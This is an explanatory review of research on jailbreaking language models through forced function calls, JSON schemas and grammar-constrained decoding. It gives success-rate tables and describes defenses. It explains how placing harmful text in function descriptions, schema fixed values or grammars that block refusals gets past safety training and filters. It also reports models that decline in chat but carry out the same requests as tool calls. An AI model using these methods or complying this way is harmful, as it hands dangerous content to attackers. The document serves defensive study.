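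The evidence supports both of Wu and colleagues' main causes, weaker safety training for arguments and the caller's power to force a call, but their relative weight depends on the model. The evidence for the first is indirect, since it shows that models behaved differently in the two settings, not how the companies had trained them. The models also tended to write short arguments, which is consistent with a training gap. The researchers attribute this tendency to short arguments in the training data. If that is right, the models had seen few long arguments of any sort, and probably few refusals written as arguments.

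Each rate is based on 50 requests, so a single request changes it by two percentage points. Claude's 0% in chat is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and Gemini's 86% with a true rate of about 73% to 94%. The drops in the table are far too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences between models deserve little weight.

The study also used only one attack design, which its authors name as its main limitation. They wrote it for function calls, so its failure in chat doesn't show how well the models would resist an attack written for chat. The other attacks had already shown that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could fail badly in chat.

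The harmful text can also appear outside the arguments. In the test where GPT-4o repeated its argument in the final reply, the success rate was 80% on one try and 96% within five. The researchers then built a custom GPT, a tailored version of ChatGPT that can call functions through a feature called actions, and it produced harmful answers to all 50 requests. The person who sets up a custom GPT writes the function definitions, but anyone chatting with it sees the final reply, so a weakness that appears to concern only developers can also affect ordinary users.

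### Gemini's filter

Gemini's API had a safety filter that could check both the input and the output. When Wu and colleagues ran two of the chat attacks, the filter stopped 34% and 30% of the harmful requests. It did not trigger during the function attack.

The function attack put the harmful request in the function's description and the harmful answer in the argument. The user's message was a short, harmless instruction to call the function. The simplest explanation for why the filter flagged nothing is that it read only messages and ordinary reply text. Alternatively, it may have read the other fields and classified their contents as acceptable. The researchers could have tested which explanation was right by sending the text of a harmful argument through the filter as ordinary prose, but they report no such test. The observation dates from 2024 and describes one company's filter.

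Even so, the filter complicates the other Gemini results. It was known to work on chat messages, so when the researchers moved the function text into one, some of the fall from 86% to 4% may have come from blocking by the filter rather than refusals by the model. The comparison between attacks has the same problem, since the filter could have stopped the chat attacks but apparently not the function attack. Wu and colleagues treat the missing filter as a secondary cause because it doesn't change how safe the model itself is. But it may matter just as much to someone running the service, since a working filter could have caught answers that the model failed to refuse.

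### Safety notes added to the request

Wu and colleagues also tested a simple defense while still forcing the function calls. They added a note telling the model to check whether the function was safe before calling it and to return an apology as the argument if it was harmful.

Putting this note at the end of the function's description cut the attack's success rate within five tries to 0% on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 100% to 10% on GPT-4-1106-preview. Putting it at the end of the user's message worked equally well on three of the four models, but GPT-4o still gave harmful answers to half the requests.

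Models stopped giving harmful answers when the note was added, even though the call was still forced. They could therefore still refuse, although Wu and colleagues describe a forced call as taking away that ability. A forced call removes the usual place for a refusal, but a free-text argument can also hold one, and the note included an instruction to put it there. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from this instruction and how much from the note's reminder to check for harm.

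In this attack the caller writes both the user's message and the function description, so a caller with bad intentions won't add the defensive note. The company running the model would have to insert it into every request, and an attacker who knew about it could write instructions to counter it. The researchers didn't test such counterattacks. They also didn't test the note on harmless calls, so its false positive rate is unknown. A longer guard prompt that Liu and colleagues tried in 2026 worked well on some models and poorly on others.

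Wu and colleagues discuss three other defenses but don't fully test them. Removing the setting that forces a function call would leave only optional calls, so developers would have to write more precise prompts to get the calls they need. Safety training on function calls would improve the model itself, but it would require collecting examples and might make the model's calls less accurate. A filter on the call could catch harmful text, but an attacker might encode that text in a form that the model can interpret but the filter doesn't detect.

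### The same method on newer models

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues reran the 2024 attack as a baseline for their own work. They tested six commercial models on harmful requests from JailbreakBench (100 requests) and SafeBench-Tiny (50 requests). GPT-5.4-Nano scored each response from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 3 counted as a success. As a check, the researchers also ran HarmBench's classifier, which was trained specifically for this kind of judging.

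| Model | JailbreakBench | JailbreakBench, HarmBench classifier | SafeBench-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 4% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Qwen3-Max | 96% | 96% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 93% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Two years after the first study, a published and widely known attack still worked on most requests for four of the six models. GPT-4o was the only model in both studies. The attack's success rates against it were 90% and 98% in 2026, compared with 98% in 2024, so there is little sign that OpenAI had fixed this weakness. The studies used different requests and judges, so their results can't be compared more closely.

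Newer models were not uniformly safer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was as easy to break as GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all but five of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, where an attack used 4.9 queries on average out of the usual maximum of five. On SafeBench-Tiny, however, the same attack succeeded against Claude on 13 of 50 requests (26%), which is a reason not to rely on the 5% JailbreakBench rate alone. Even with only 50 requests in SafeBench-Tiny, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, so the difference is probably due to the requests.

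Models that resisted the old attack were still vulnerable to a new one from Liu and colleagues, which works through a function call over several turns. The new attack succeeded on 98.3% of JailbreakBench requests on average and on 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

To find out how much function calling contributed, they ran a version of this method without the extended conversation, once with function calls and once as plain chat with the same framing and examples. On SafeBench-Tiny, the average success rate was 92% with function calls and 42% without. As in 2024, the effect varied greatly by model:

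| Model | With function calls | Plain chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Max | 98% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 96% |

The gap between chat and function calls was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave no harmful answers in chat, even with up to nine tries per request, but gave them for 44 of 50 requests when the same material was requested as function arguments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had shown the same pattern in 2024. The low rate on the older attack may therefore mean that Anthropic's training covered that attack, or attacks like it, without making Claude refuse as reliably in function arguments as in chat. DeepSeek-V4-Flash complied almost every time in both settings.

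Unlike the old method, the new one lets the model decline to call the function and reply in text. Its success is thus evidence that function calls can weaken refusals even when the caller doesn't force the call, as the optional-call results for Claude and Gemini had suggested. One possible reason, which Liu and colleagues draw from a small open-weight model, is that tool definitions enter the context beside the system's own rules.

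Human reviewers largely agreed with the automated judge on Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to the new method. They put the method's success rate on SafeBench-Tiny at 97%, compared with the judge's 98%. The researchers say their results apply to the models and safeguards they tested, which will change. Newer versions of several of these models are already in use.

### The end of forced calls on newer Claude models

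One such change came on September 1, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, requests that use either setting that forces a function call fail with a 400 error. The settings that make function calls optional or turn them off work as before.

Claude Mythos Preview did not accept forced calls, but the models that followed it, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, do. Since Fable 5.1, rejecting them has become the norm. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both of those models and Claude Opus 5.5 reject forced calls. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* adds Sonnet 5.5 to that group and notes that the earlier Sonnet models and Claude Haiku 4.5 accept them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model as a legacy version and Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as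 current. At least the first three of these current models reject forced calls.

Anthropic's stated reason for rejecting forced function calls is the quality of the arguments, not safety. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, and a forced call would skip that step. The model would then reason inside the arguments, which makes them worse. This explanation fits the Fable models and Opus 5.5, where developers can't turn reasoning off. It fits Sonnet 5.5 less well, because that model has a setting for responding without reasoning first but still rejects forced calls. The Sonnet guide gives no separate reason.

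Whatever the motive, the change has a safety benefit. A forced call prevents a model from reasoning first or answering in prose, both of which give it a chance to decline. In Wu and colleagues' test, success fell by 54 to 96 points when calls were optional, which gives a rough idea of the effect. But a third of the requests still succeeded on two of the three models, all of which are now old. Liu and colleagues' method is a stronger reason for caution because it doesn't require a forced call. The newest Claude model they tested was Sonnet 4.5, so their figures can't be applied to Fable 5.1 or its successors.

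The restriction also applies only to these models. Callers can still force function calls on older Claude models and through OpenAI's and Google's APIs, and anyone running an open-weight model can write the start of a call themselves.

### What developers have to change

A service might read invoices and save the amount due through a function. If the model is forced to call the function, every invoice produces a call, even if the arguments are sometimes wrong. If the call is optional, the model might just reply that the total is 240 euros, which is correct but saves nothing to the database.

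Existing code fails until someone changes it, even if the developer never used an Anthropic setting directly. LiteLLM, a gateway that lets one program use models from many companies, translates OpenAI's `required` setting into Anthropic's `any`. A request that uses `required` and worked on Fable 5 therefore gets an error from Fable 5.1. The token-counting endpoint returns the same error.

The right replacement depends on why the developer forced the call. Many developers only wanted JSON in a fixed format, and Anthropic recommends structured outputs for this, which need no function. A developer who needs a call should leave the setting on `auto`, name the function in the prompt and mark it as strict, so that any call matches its schema. If the application can't continue without a call, the developer can add a system message after the user's latest turn, saying that the call is required and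 should come first in the response. Some cloud platforms don't support system messages in that position.

None of these options guarantees a function call. Strict mode controls the format of any call the model makes, but the model can still answer in prose instead. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 reliably follows explicit instructions to use a tool, but gives no figure. Even if the model followed the instruction 99.5% of the time, a service processing 100,000 invoices a day would get 500 replies a day with no function call.

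Strict mode has limits. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools in a request to Sonnet 5.5 and supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. Its toolsets for operating a computer or a browser can't be strict. On Fable 5.1 and 5.2, organizations that manage their own encryption keys can use neither strict tools nor structured outputs, so their code has to check every argument.

A program that once expected a function call every time now has to handle at least three outcomes: a call, an ordinary text reply, or a response that stops with the reason "refusal". If a text reply merely omits the call, the program can usually repeat the request. It shouldn't do so automatically if the text is a refusal, because each retry gives a harmful request another chance to succeed.

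## JSON schemas and grammars that force text into the output

Anthropic recommends structured outputs to developers who can no longer force a function call. However, a schema contains text as well as formatting rules, and constrained decoding makes the model include some of the caller's text in its response.

### The words in a schema

Suppose a travel company wants the weather assistant's reply as a JSON object. Its schema can hold words in at least four places.

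| Part of the schema | Example | Does the text appear in the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Field name | `summary` | Yes |
| Description | "One sentence about today's weather" | No |
| Fixed value | A `source` field that must be "City Weather Service" | Yes |
| List of allowed values | A `unit` field that must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit" | One of them does |

OpenAI requires the model to fill in every field in the order the schema lists them, so the caller chooses every field name and its position. Anthropic allows optional fields and puts the required ones first. OpenAI allows a total of 120,000 characters, roughly 20,000 English words, for the names and the fixed or allowed values in one schema, not counting descriptions.

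Descriptions never appear in the output, but they can influence it if the service shows them to the model. Anthropic's code libraries use descriptions to tell the model about rules that Anthropic's grammar can't enforce. For example, if a developer's schema sets a minimum of 100 for a number, the library moves that rule into the field's description.

Field names can work as instructions too. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gave seven small open-weight models GSM8K math word problems and required JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field. The reasoning field had either the neutral name `steps` or a name that was an instruction to work step by step. Changing only the name the decoder enforced raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 81.3% to 89.1% and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's from 60.5% to 48.5%.

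The prompt still showed the old name in that comparison, so the Llama model's drop may partly reflect the mismatch. When the prompt and the decoder both used the longer name, six of the seven models, including the Llama model, did better than with `steps`. This matched setup is more realistic for a service that copies the schema into the prompt. On a harder set of problems, most effects of the decoder's field name were too small to distinguish from chance.

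Anthropic compiles each schema into a grammar and caches it for up to 24 hours, separately from the messages and without the same protections for health data. It therefore tells customers to keep patient information out of field names, fixed values, lists of allowed values and patterns. Handling schemas separately can also matter for safety, because a filter that checks only messages misses whatever the schema contains.

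### A field with one allowed value

Suppose it is sunny and 25 degrees in Paris. The schema requires an `outlook` field whose only allowed value is "snow", followed by an `advice` field that accepts any text. Without the schema, the model might write "sunny" with a probability of 0.95 and "snow" with a probability of 0.001. The mask blocks every token that doesn't continue the word "snow", so the probability of "snow" becomes 1. (Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalization of fixed values, so Claude might write "Snow".)

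*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures in bits how much choice a grammar leaves the model. The measure ranges from zero for a fixed string to close to log₂|V| bits per token for unconstrained text, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that upper limit is about 17 bits per token.

The model then writes the `advice` field much more freely, but "snow" is now part of its context. If the model recommends boots 70% of the time after writing "snow", 70% of the replies will pair snow with boots. Without the fixed value, only 0.07% would, because the model would choose "snow" itself only 0.1% of the time.

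The fixed value always appears, but what follows still depends on the model. It could use the `advice` field to point out that snow is unlikely at 25 degrees. Likewise, if the fixed text is a harmful request or the start of a harmful answer, the model has to write it. It may then continue in the same direction or decline in the next text field.

### Forced text compared with prefill

A fixed value and a prefill both make the model continue from words it didn't choose. But a prefill can supply only the beginning of a response, while a schema can place fixed text anywhere in the object, including between fields the model fills in freely. The caller can therefore reintroduce their wording after the model has started to move away from it. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe schema attacks as going deeper than prefill.

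A schema also constrains what the model writes after the fixed text, because the next words have to fit the next field, whereas after a prefill the model can write any token. Many schemas include a text field that could hold a refusal, but a schema made up only of numbers and short lists has no room for one.

Forced text is easier to filter than a prefill in one respect. The model writes a schema's fixed values as part of its response, so a classifier run on the whole response checks them together with the text the model adds.

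Forcing text this way requires control of the schema, which anyone who calls the API directly has. Zhang and colleagues add that a schema can come from a malicious outside tool or a compromised server, in which case the developer may not know what it contains. The problem also affects function-call arguments, since Anthropic uses the same grammar system for strict function calls.

### Success rates when the schema carries the request

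Zhang and colleagues presented the main study of these attacks at ACM CCS 2026, a computer security conference. They tested 13 models with requests from five benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench, SorryBench and StrongREJECT) and used GPT-4o to judge the responses. They counted an attack as successful only if the model produced specific harmful content and no filter in the test had flagged the request.

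Their first class of attack puts the harmful text openly in the schema and keeps the prompt harmless. The table gives each model's average over the five benchmarks.

| Model | Plain request | Harmful text in the schema | Same attack with a classifier reading the schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 15.2% | 99.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 22.3% | 98.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 90.1% | 7.6% |
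| Average | 20.6% | 95.8% | 7.9% |

The classifier was Llama Guard 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It didn't need to be especially capable because the harmful text was visible in the schema. With the classifier on, the schema attack was less successful than asking directly, because the classifier checked only schemas and didn't block direct requests.

The schema attack succeeded on 95.8% to 100% of AdvBench requests across nine models, with or without JBShield, a defense that examines only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with two serving programs and two grammar engines. The success rates were nearly the same, which suggests that the weakness comes from constrained decoding in general and not from a bug in one library.

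The other class of attack splits the intent between the prompt and the schema, so neither looks harmful alone. Zhang and colleagues report these averages for four more capable models.

| Model | No classifier | Classifier reading the schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7% | 93.1% |

The classifier that stopped most of the open attacks caught almost none of these, detecting only 1.7% of them on AdvBench. The figures in the second column all match those in the first reduced by 1.7%, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured separately on each benchmark. The real rates on the other four benchmarks could differ somewhat, but the classifier would have to detect many times more attacks to change the conclusion. A classifier that read the prompt and schema together also missed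 most of the attacks.

More capable models were not safer against this attack. It succeeded less often against GPT-4o mini, at 86.4%, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning rather than refusals, because the model sometimes failed to work out what the attacker wanted. Stronger models also gave answers that were more useful to an attacker. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that multiplies the attack's success rate by the average of two ratings, for how convincing and how specific the answers were.

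GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the tested models. Zhang and colleagues give no plain-request baseline for the four more capable models, so it is unclear how much the attack added to their rates. They left out Anthropic's models because the company's API had no comparable schema feature at the time. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a public beta of such a feature for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, and it now works with all of the company's models.

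### Circuit breakers

A defense that relies on the model refusing in its opening words doesn't help much if the schema supplies those words. Circuit breakers can act later in the response. As a model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers, called representations, that encode what the text is about. Circuit-breaker training teaches the model to redirect representations associated with harmful content, so that a harmful answer breaks down partway through.

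Zhang and colleagues compared the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a public version trained in this way. They used the first 50 AdvBench requests and ran both models on their own machines with the grammar engine XGrammar. For the prompt-only attack, they used AutoDAN-Turbo, an existing method that searches for jailbreak prompts with language models.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
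|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 82% | 6% |
| Harmful text in the schema | 84% | 32% |
| Intent spread over prompt and schema | 24% | 14% |
| Prompt attack and harmful schema combined | 94% | 78% |

Circuit breakers worked well against the prompt attack and fairly well against the schema attack, where they prevented more than half of the successes. The spread attack is a poor test of the defense because the original model could rarely follow it, and the difference between 24% and 14% is only five requests.

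The combined attack produced the most worrying result, succeeding on 78% of requests to the protected model. If the two attacks had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 36%. The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 50 requests. Each attack seems to have removed an obstacle for the other.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompt's framing keeps the model from forming the harmful representation that circuit breakers target, and that the schema then commits the model to a harmful answer. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis, because they measured only the responses. Their evidence also comes from one small model that was already old when they published.

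The defense did not clearly worsen performance on harmless requests. Both models filled in 200 real schemas, 50 at each of four difficulty levels. The original model produced valid output for 146 schemas, and the model with circuit breakers did so for 148. The largest gap was at the hardest level, where the protected model succeeded on three more schemas, or six percentage points.

But this test checked only whether the output matched the schema. XGrammar was already enforcing the format for both models, so a model could have written worse answers and still passed. A developer who wanted to use circuit breakers would also need to compare the accuracy of the values in the fields.

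### Why the model can't simply stop

A model writing ordinary prose can end a harmful answer at any point by producing a stop token, the special token that marks the end of a response. A grammar can block that token too. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the exact rule. Let x be the output so far and L(G) the set of all complete outputs that the grammar G accepts. The mask M then treats ordinary tokens and stop tokens differently:

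- for an ordinary token v, M(v) = 1 if some text y exists such that x followed by v and y is in L(G)
- for a stop token, M = 1 only if x is already in L(G)

The mask allows an ordinary token if the output can still be completed after it, but allows a stop token only once the output is complete. Suppose the weather schema requires a city, a temperature and a summary, and the model has written only the city. The object still lacks two fields and a closing brace, so even if the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.99, the mask sets it to zero and the model has to continue with the temperature.

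*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a grammar determines where generation stops as well as which tokens may appear. After the closing brace, the model can't add a sentence warning that the summary may be unsafe, because that sentence would make the output invalid.

This weakens any defense that trains a model to end the response when it detects harmful content. Zhang and colleagues write that under a schema, the model's signal to stop can appear only as a degraded continuation. The model might close a text field early, leave a list empty or fill the remaining fields with nonsense. Any of these may prevent harm, but the application still receives a valid object and may treat it as a normal answer.

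Software outside the model can still end the response, because the mask affects only the model's choice of tokens. A length limit can cut off an object halfway through, and so can a safety classifier. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* describes classifiers that read a response as the model writes it and end it with the stop reason "refusal". A schema can't prevent this, but the classifier still has to recognize the content as harmful.

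### Harmless answers in the required format

Another option is to train the model to write something harmless that the grammar accepts. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, tested this for programming languages. A Python grammar contains no harmful text, but it rules out a refusal written as an ordinary sentence. Applying such a grammar to malicious coding requests raised the average attack success rate from 54.9% to 81.8% on five models they ran themselves, and from 22.0% to 67.4% on five models they reached through APIs, including GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2.7. The share of responses with code that did what the request asked was lower, but it still rose from 11.0% to 36.6% on the API models.

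GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini often responded to the grammar with a placeholder statement that does nothing. This is a reasonable way to decline in code, but it works only if the grammar allows the placeholder. When the researchers used a stricter grammar that excluded it, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 rose from 55.5% to 70.3% on one set of 182 requests. An attacker who controls the grammar can exclude any fixed refusal phrase in the same way.

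Zhang, Lu and Li therefore trained three models to give varied harmless answers. For each malicious request, the training data ranked a refusal in ordinary language first, harmless code unrelated to the request second, and malicious code last. If the grammar blocks the refusal, the trained model should choose the harmless code. The harmless examples came from a large collection of ordinary programs, so they had no common pattern that a grammar could easily exclude.

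The researchers also trained a comparison model on refusals alone. These are the average success rates for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two sets of malicious requests:

| Training | No grammar | Python grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 83.1% |
| Extra training on ordinary refusals | 5.4% | 77.4% |
| Training on refusals and harmless code | 2.1% | 5.6% |

Training on ordinary refusals made the model much safer when its output was unconstrained, but hardly helped under the grammar. A good result on a normal refusal test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves when the caller rules out prose. Training that included harmless code also made the model safer under the grammar, and only slightly reduced its performance on ordinary programming tasks.

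The test and the process that produced the malicious training examples both used a Python grammar, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with JSON schemas. JSON makes the problem easier in one way, because its text fields can usually hold an ordinary refusal. But harmless values may be harder to choose. A developer who asks for a program will probably notice getting an unrelated one, whereas an invented temperature or invoice total could pass unnoticed, and the application would have no sign that the model had declined.

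### Refusal and warning tokens that no schema can mask

Zhang and colleagues propose changing the decoder so that a schema can't block certain safety signals. One version adds a refusal token that the mask always allows. In the earlier example, the opening of a refusal had a probability of 0.90 and the opening brace had 0.06. An ordinary mask leaves only the brace. If the refusal were a single exempt token, the decoder would divide both probabilities by their sum, 0.96, giving the refusal about 94% and the brace about 6%, close to their original probabilities.

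The other version is a warning token. The model would produce it when it classified the content as unsafe, and the decoder would remove it from the output and continue from the same point in the grammar. The application would receive a valid object together with a warning. This would suit a service that reviews suspicious responses without interrupting them.

A model would have to be trained to use either token, since it gives almost no probability to a token it has never learned to use. The training would also have to cover refusals late in a response. If a model has learned to refuse only in the first few words, a token that remains available after a harmful fixed value won't help much.

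Zhang and colleagues add that a service could record which tokens came from the caller's schema and which the model chose. A safety researcher may have a model fill in a report that quotes a harmful question and answer, and an attacker can obtain a response that looks the same. An output classifier can't distinguish the two from the text alone, but with a record of each token's source, it could determine whether the model had only repeated quoted text or had written the harmful answer.

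A refusal token would break the main guarantee that constrained decoding gives developers, which is that every completed output matches the schema. A program that shows fields as they arrive might already have displayed the city and temperature when the refusal came. Programs that save each object to a database would need separate code to handle partial objects. A warning token would keep the format intact, but it would protect people only if the application or the service acted on it.

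False positives would also add up over a long response. If the model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the refusal token by mistake at each position, a harmless response of 1,000 tokens would end in a refusal about 10% of the time. A service could reduce these errors by allowing the token only at certain points, such as the start of each field, but some harmful text would then get through before the next such point.

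Some of this disruption already happens, because a refusal on OpenAI's or Anthropic's service can override the schema. According to Anthropic, a refusal returns the success status code 200, so a developer who monitors only errors won't see it. The response also includes details of the policy category behind the refusal.

To the caller, these refusals look much like the refusal token that Zhang and colleagues propose. Neither company's documentation explains how the model's own refusals bypass the grammar, so they may use an exempt token, a check before the grammar starts or something else. Having a way to refuse also doesn't ensure that a model will refuse. OpenAI has offered its refusal field since launch, yet the open schema attack succeeded on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 99.2% of the time. Either the model could no longer refuse once the forced text had begun, or it could but rarely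 did so.

Open-source software can already exempt part of a response from a grammar. SGLang's *Structured outputs for reasoning models* describes a setting that lifts the grammar while a model is reasoning and restores it for the final answer. Anthropic similarly resets its grammar between sections of a response. A refusal token exempt from the grammar would extend this idea, but SGLang's setting doesn't provide one, so a model can conclude in its reasoning that it should refuse and still have to answer with a JSON object.

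Refusal or warning tokens that a grammar can't mask don't appear to be a standard feature of any major decoding library, though a smaller project may have added them. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), which introduces a new version of XGrammar, describes the software as suited to enforcing format, not to changing the meaning of a response. The developers of the library, the model and the serving software would have to agree on what such a token means. Someone running an open-weight model at home could still bypass it, as they could a ban on prefill.

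### Disclosure and fixes

Zhang and colleagues reported the vulnerability to OpenAI and Google in early 2025 and published after the agreed secrecy period ended. They also notified the maintainers of XGrammar, who acknowledged the issue, though that doesn't mean it was fixed. It is hard to say what a fix in the library alone would look like, because XGrammar applied the schema as written.

OpenAI and Google may have added protections since then, but outsiders can't see changes inside closed services. Zhang and colleagues warn against assuming that any particular service is safe. GPT-5 came out several months after the disclosure, and the spread attack still succeeded on it 94.3% of the time. Both companies have released newer models since the tests, so a developer who accepts schemas from outside would have to test the current ones.

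## Why models refuse less when the output format is fixed

Research suggests four possible reasons why models refuse less when the output format is fixed, and each leads to its own prediction. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a refusal token would help a model that has no way to decline under a schema, but not one that never learned to decline in JSON.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
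|---|---|
| Safety training consisted mostly of chat | Refusals weaken in any unfamiliar format, even one with room to decline, and training in that format restores them |
| The format offers no valid way to refuse | Refusals return once the format includes a way to decline |
| Forced text commits the model to a course | The format alone does little, and refusals fall when the caller supplies harmful words |
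| Format rules compete with safety rules for priority | A stronger safety instruction restores refusals while the format stays the same |

These causes can act together. A forced function call, for example, is an unfamiliar format that also removes the usual place for a refusal.

### Refusals learned in chat

AI companies rarely publish their safety training data, so most of the evidence comes from comparing a model's behavior in chat with its behavior elsewhere. In 2024 tests, for example, Wu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had weaker refusals in optional function calls than in chat.

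*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found a similar gap for unsafe actions taken through tools. Across 2,304 prompts, models often declined a request in chat but carried it out when they had tools. In the worst cases, models with tools carried out 66% of the requests they had declined in chat. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that some models declined a request in text but still made the forbidden tool call. Safety prompts made this less common but didn't eliminate it.

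*Behavior Beyond Text* also looked in five models for the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in chat. In four of them, the signal was weaker while the model chose an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Restoring the signal stopped only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models, mostly by making the model drop the call instead of making a safe one. Something else about having tools must therefore also contribute.

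*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls. The researchers trained several small models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. In three combinations of model and training method, the models made fewer retrieval calls for harmful requests and still behaved normally on harmless test requests. Training damaged other models. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B produced repeated tool-call tokens. Chat training can therefore affect tool calls, but not reliably. The researchers ran each combination only once, so different models might succeed or fail in another run.

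In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested constrained decoding on 11 models. It often helped base models but frequently made instruction-tuned models worse at writing tasks, because it replaced their usual prose with structured text to which they assigned lower probability. Safety training happens in the same later stage of training as instruction tuning, so it may also be tied to ordinary prose. The support for this is indirect, since the study measured output quality and not refusals.

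### Multiple-choice questions with only harmful answers

The most detailed evidence on missing refusal options comes from *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu et al., April 2026). Its 300 harmful how-to questions, written in Chinese and translated into English, cover public disorder, deception, violence, fraud and invasion of privacy. Each question has four harmful answers and no option to decline.

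The researchers put every question to 14 models in seven versions, ranging from an open question to a multiple-choice question that asked the model for a choice, an explanation and further detail. Nothing enforced the format, so a model could always decline in prose. GPT-4o judged each response under three differently worded instructions, and three of the researchers settled any disagreements. An attack succeeded if the response supported a harmful option, but giving only the option's letter didn't count. A stricter measure required concrete steps or other information that would make the harm easier to carry out.

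Most models did worst when the question demanded a choice and an explanation. On the stricter measure, the average success rate rose from 4.7% for the open question to 53.4% in Chinese, and from 5.0% to 51.7% in English. The researchers then gave six of the models a fifth option, which was to refuse. These are the results in English on the main measure:

| Model | Open question | Forced choice | Forced choice with a refusal option |
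|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.7% | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 96.7% | 6.7% |

Among the other eight models, the forced choice succeeded least often against GPT-5 mini (6.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (21.3%), and most often against Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (89% to 98%). Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between.

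Adding a refusal option nearly eliminated harmful answers from five of the six models, as one would expect if they had lacked a valid way to decline. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the option for only 2.0% of questions, declined in its own words for 33.3% and gave a harmful answer to the rest.

The lack of an option to decline can't be the only cause, though. When Chen and colleagues kept the same four harmful options and added a safety-oriented system prompt, GPT-4o's rate also fell from 34.3% to 1.3%. Rates also fell for many models when the question asked for a concrete procedure but still offered no way to decline. In Chinese, this request lowered the average rate by 21.4 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 78.0% to 6.0%. Perhaps an explicit request for steps is more like the requests that models learn to refuse in training.

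When the researchers kept the harmful questions but replaced the options with harmless ones, the stricter success rate fell from between 26.7% and 71.0% to at most 2.0% on the four models they tried. The models still chose an answer, so the multiple-choice format alone doesn't produce harmful content. However, replacing the options both removed harmful text from the prompt and gave the models a safe way to complete the task, and the result doesn't show which of these protected them.

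### Questions written by other models

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each write 300 questions in Chinese. These were far more effective than the human-written ones. The rates below are for the version that requires a choice and an explanation.

| Who wrote the questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 10.0% |
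| Qwen3-Max | 95.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 82.7% |

This seems to come mostly from the options themselves rather than from pressure to choose one. On the questions that GPT-5 wrote, Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 5.3% without the options and 91.3% when the prompt listed them but didn't ask for a choice. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write harder or more borderline questions, though they note that wording and directness may also matter.

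Borderline questions would also affect the scoring, because the main measure counts a response that supports a mildly harmful option even if it gives no usable detail. The researchers applied the stricter measure only to the human-written questions, so some of the near-perfect rates may reflect fairly mild answers.

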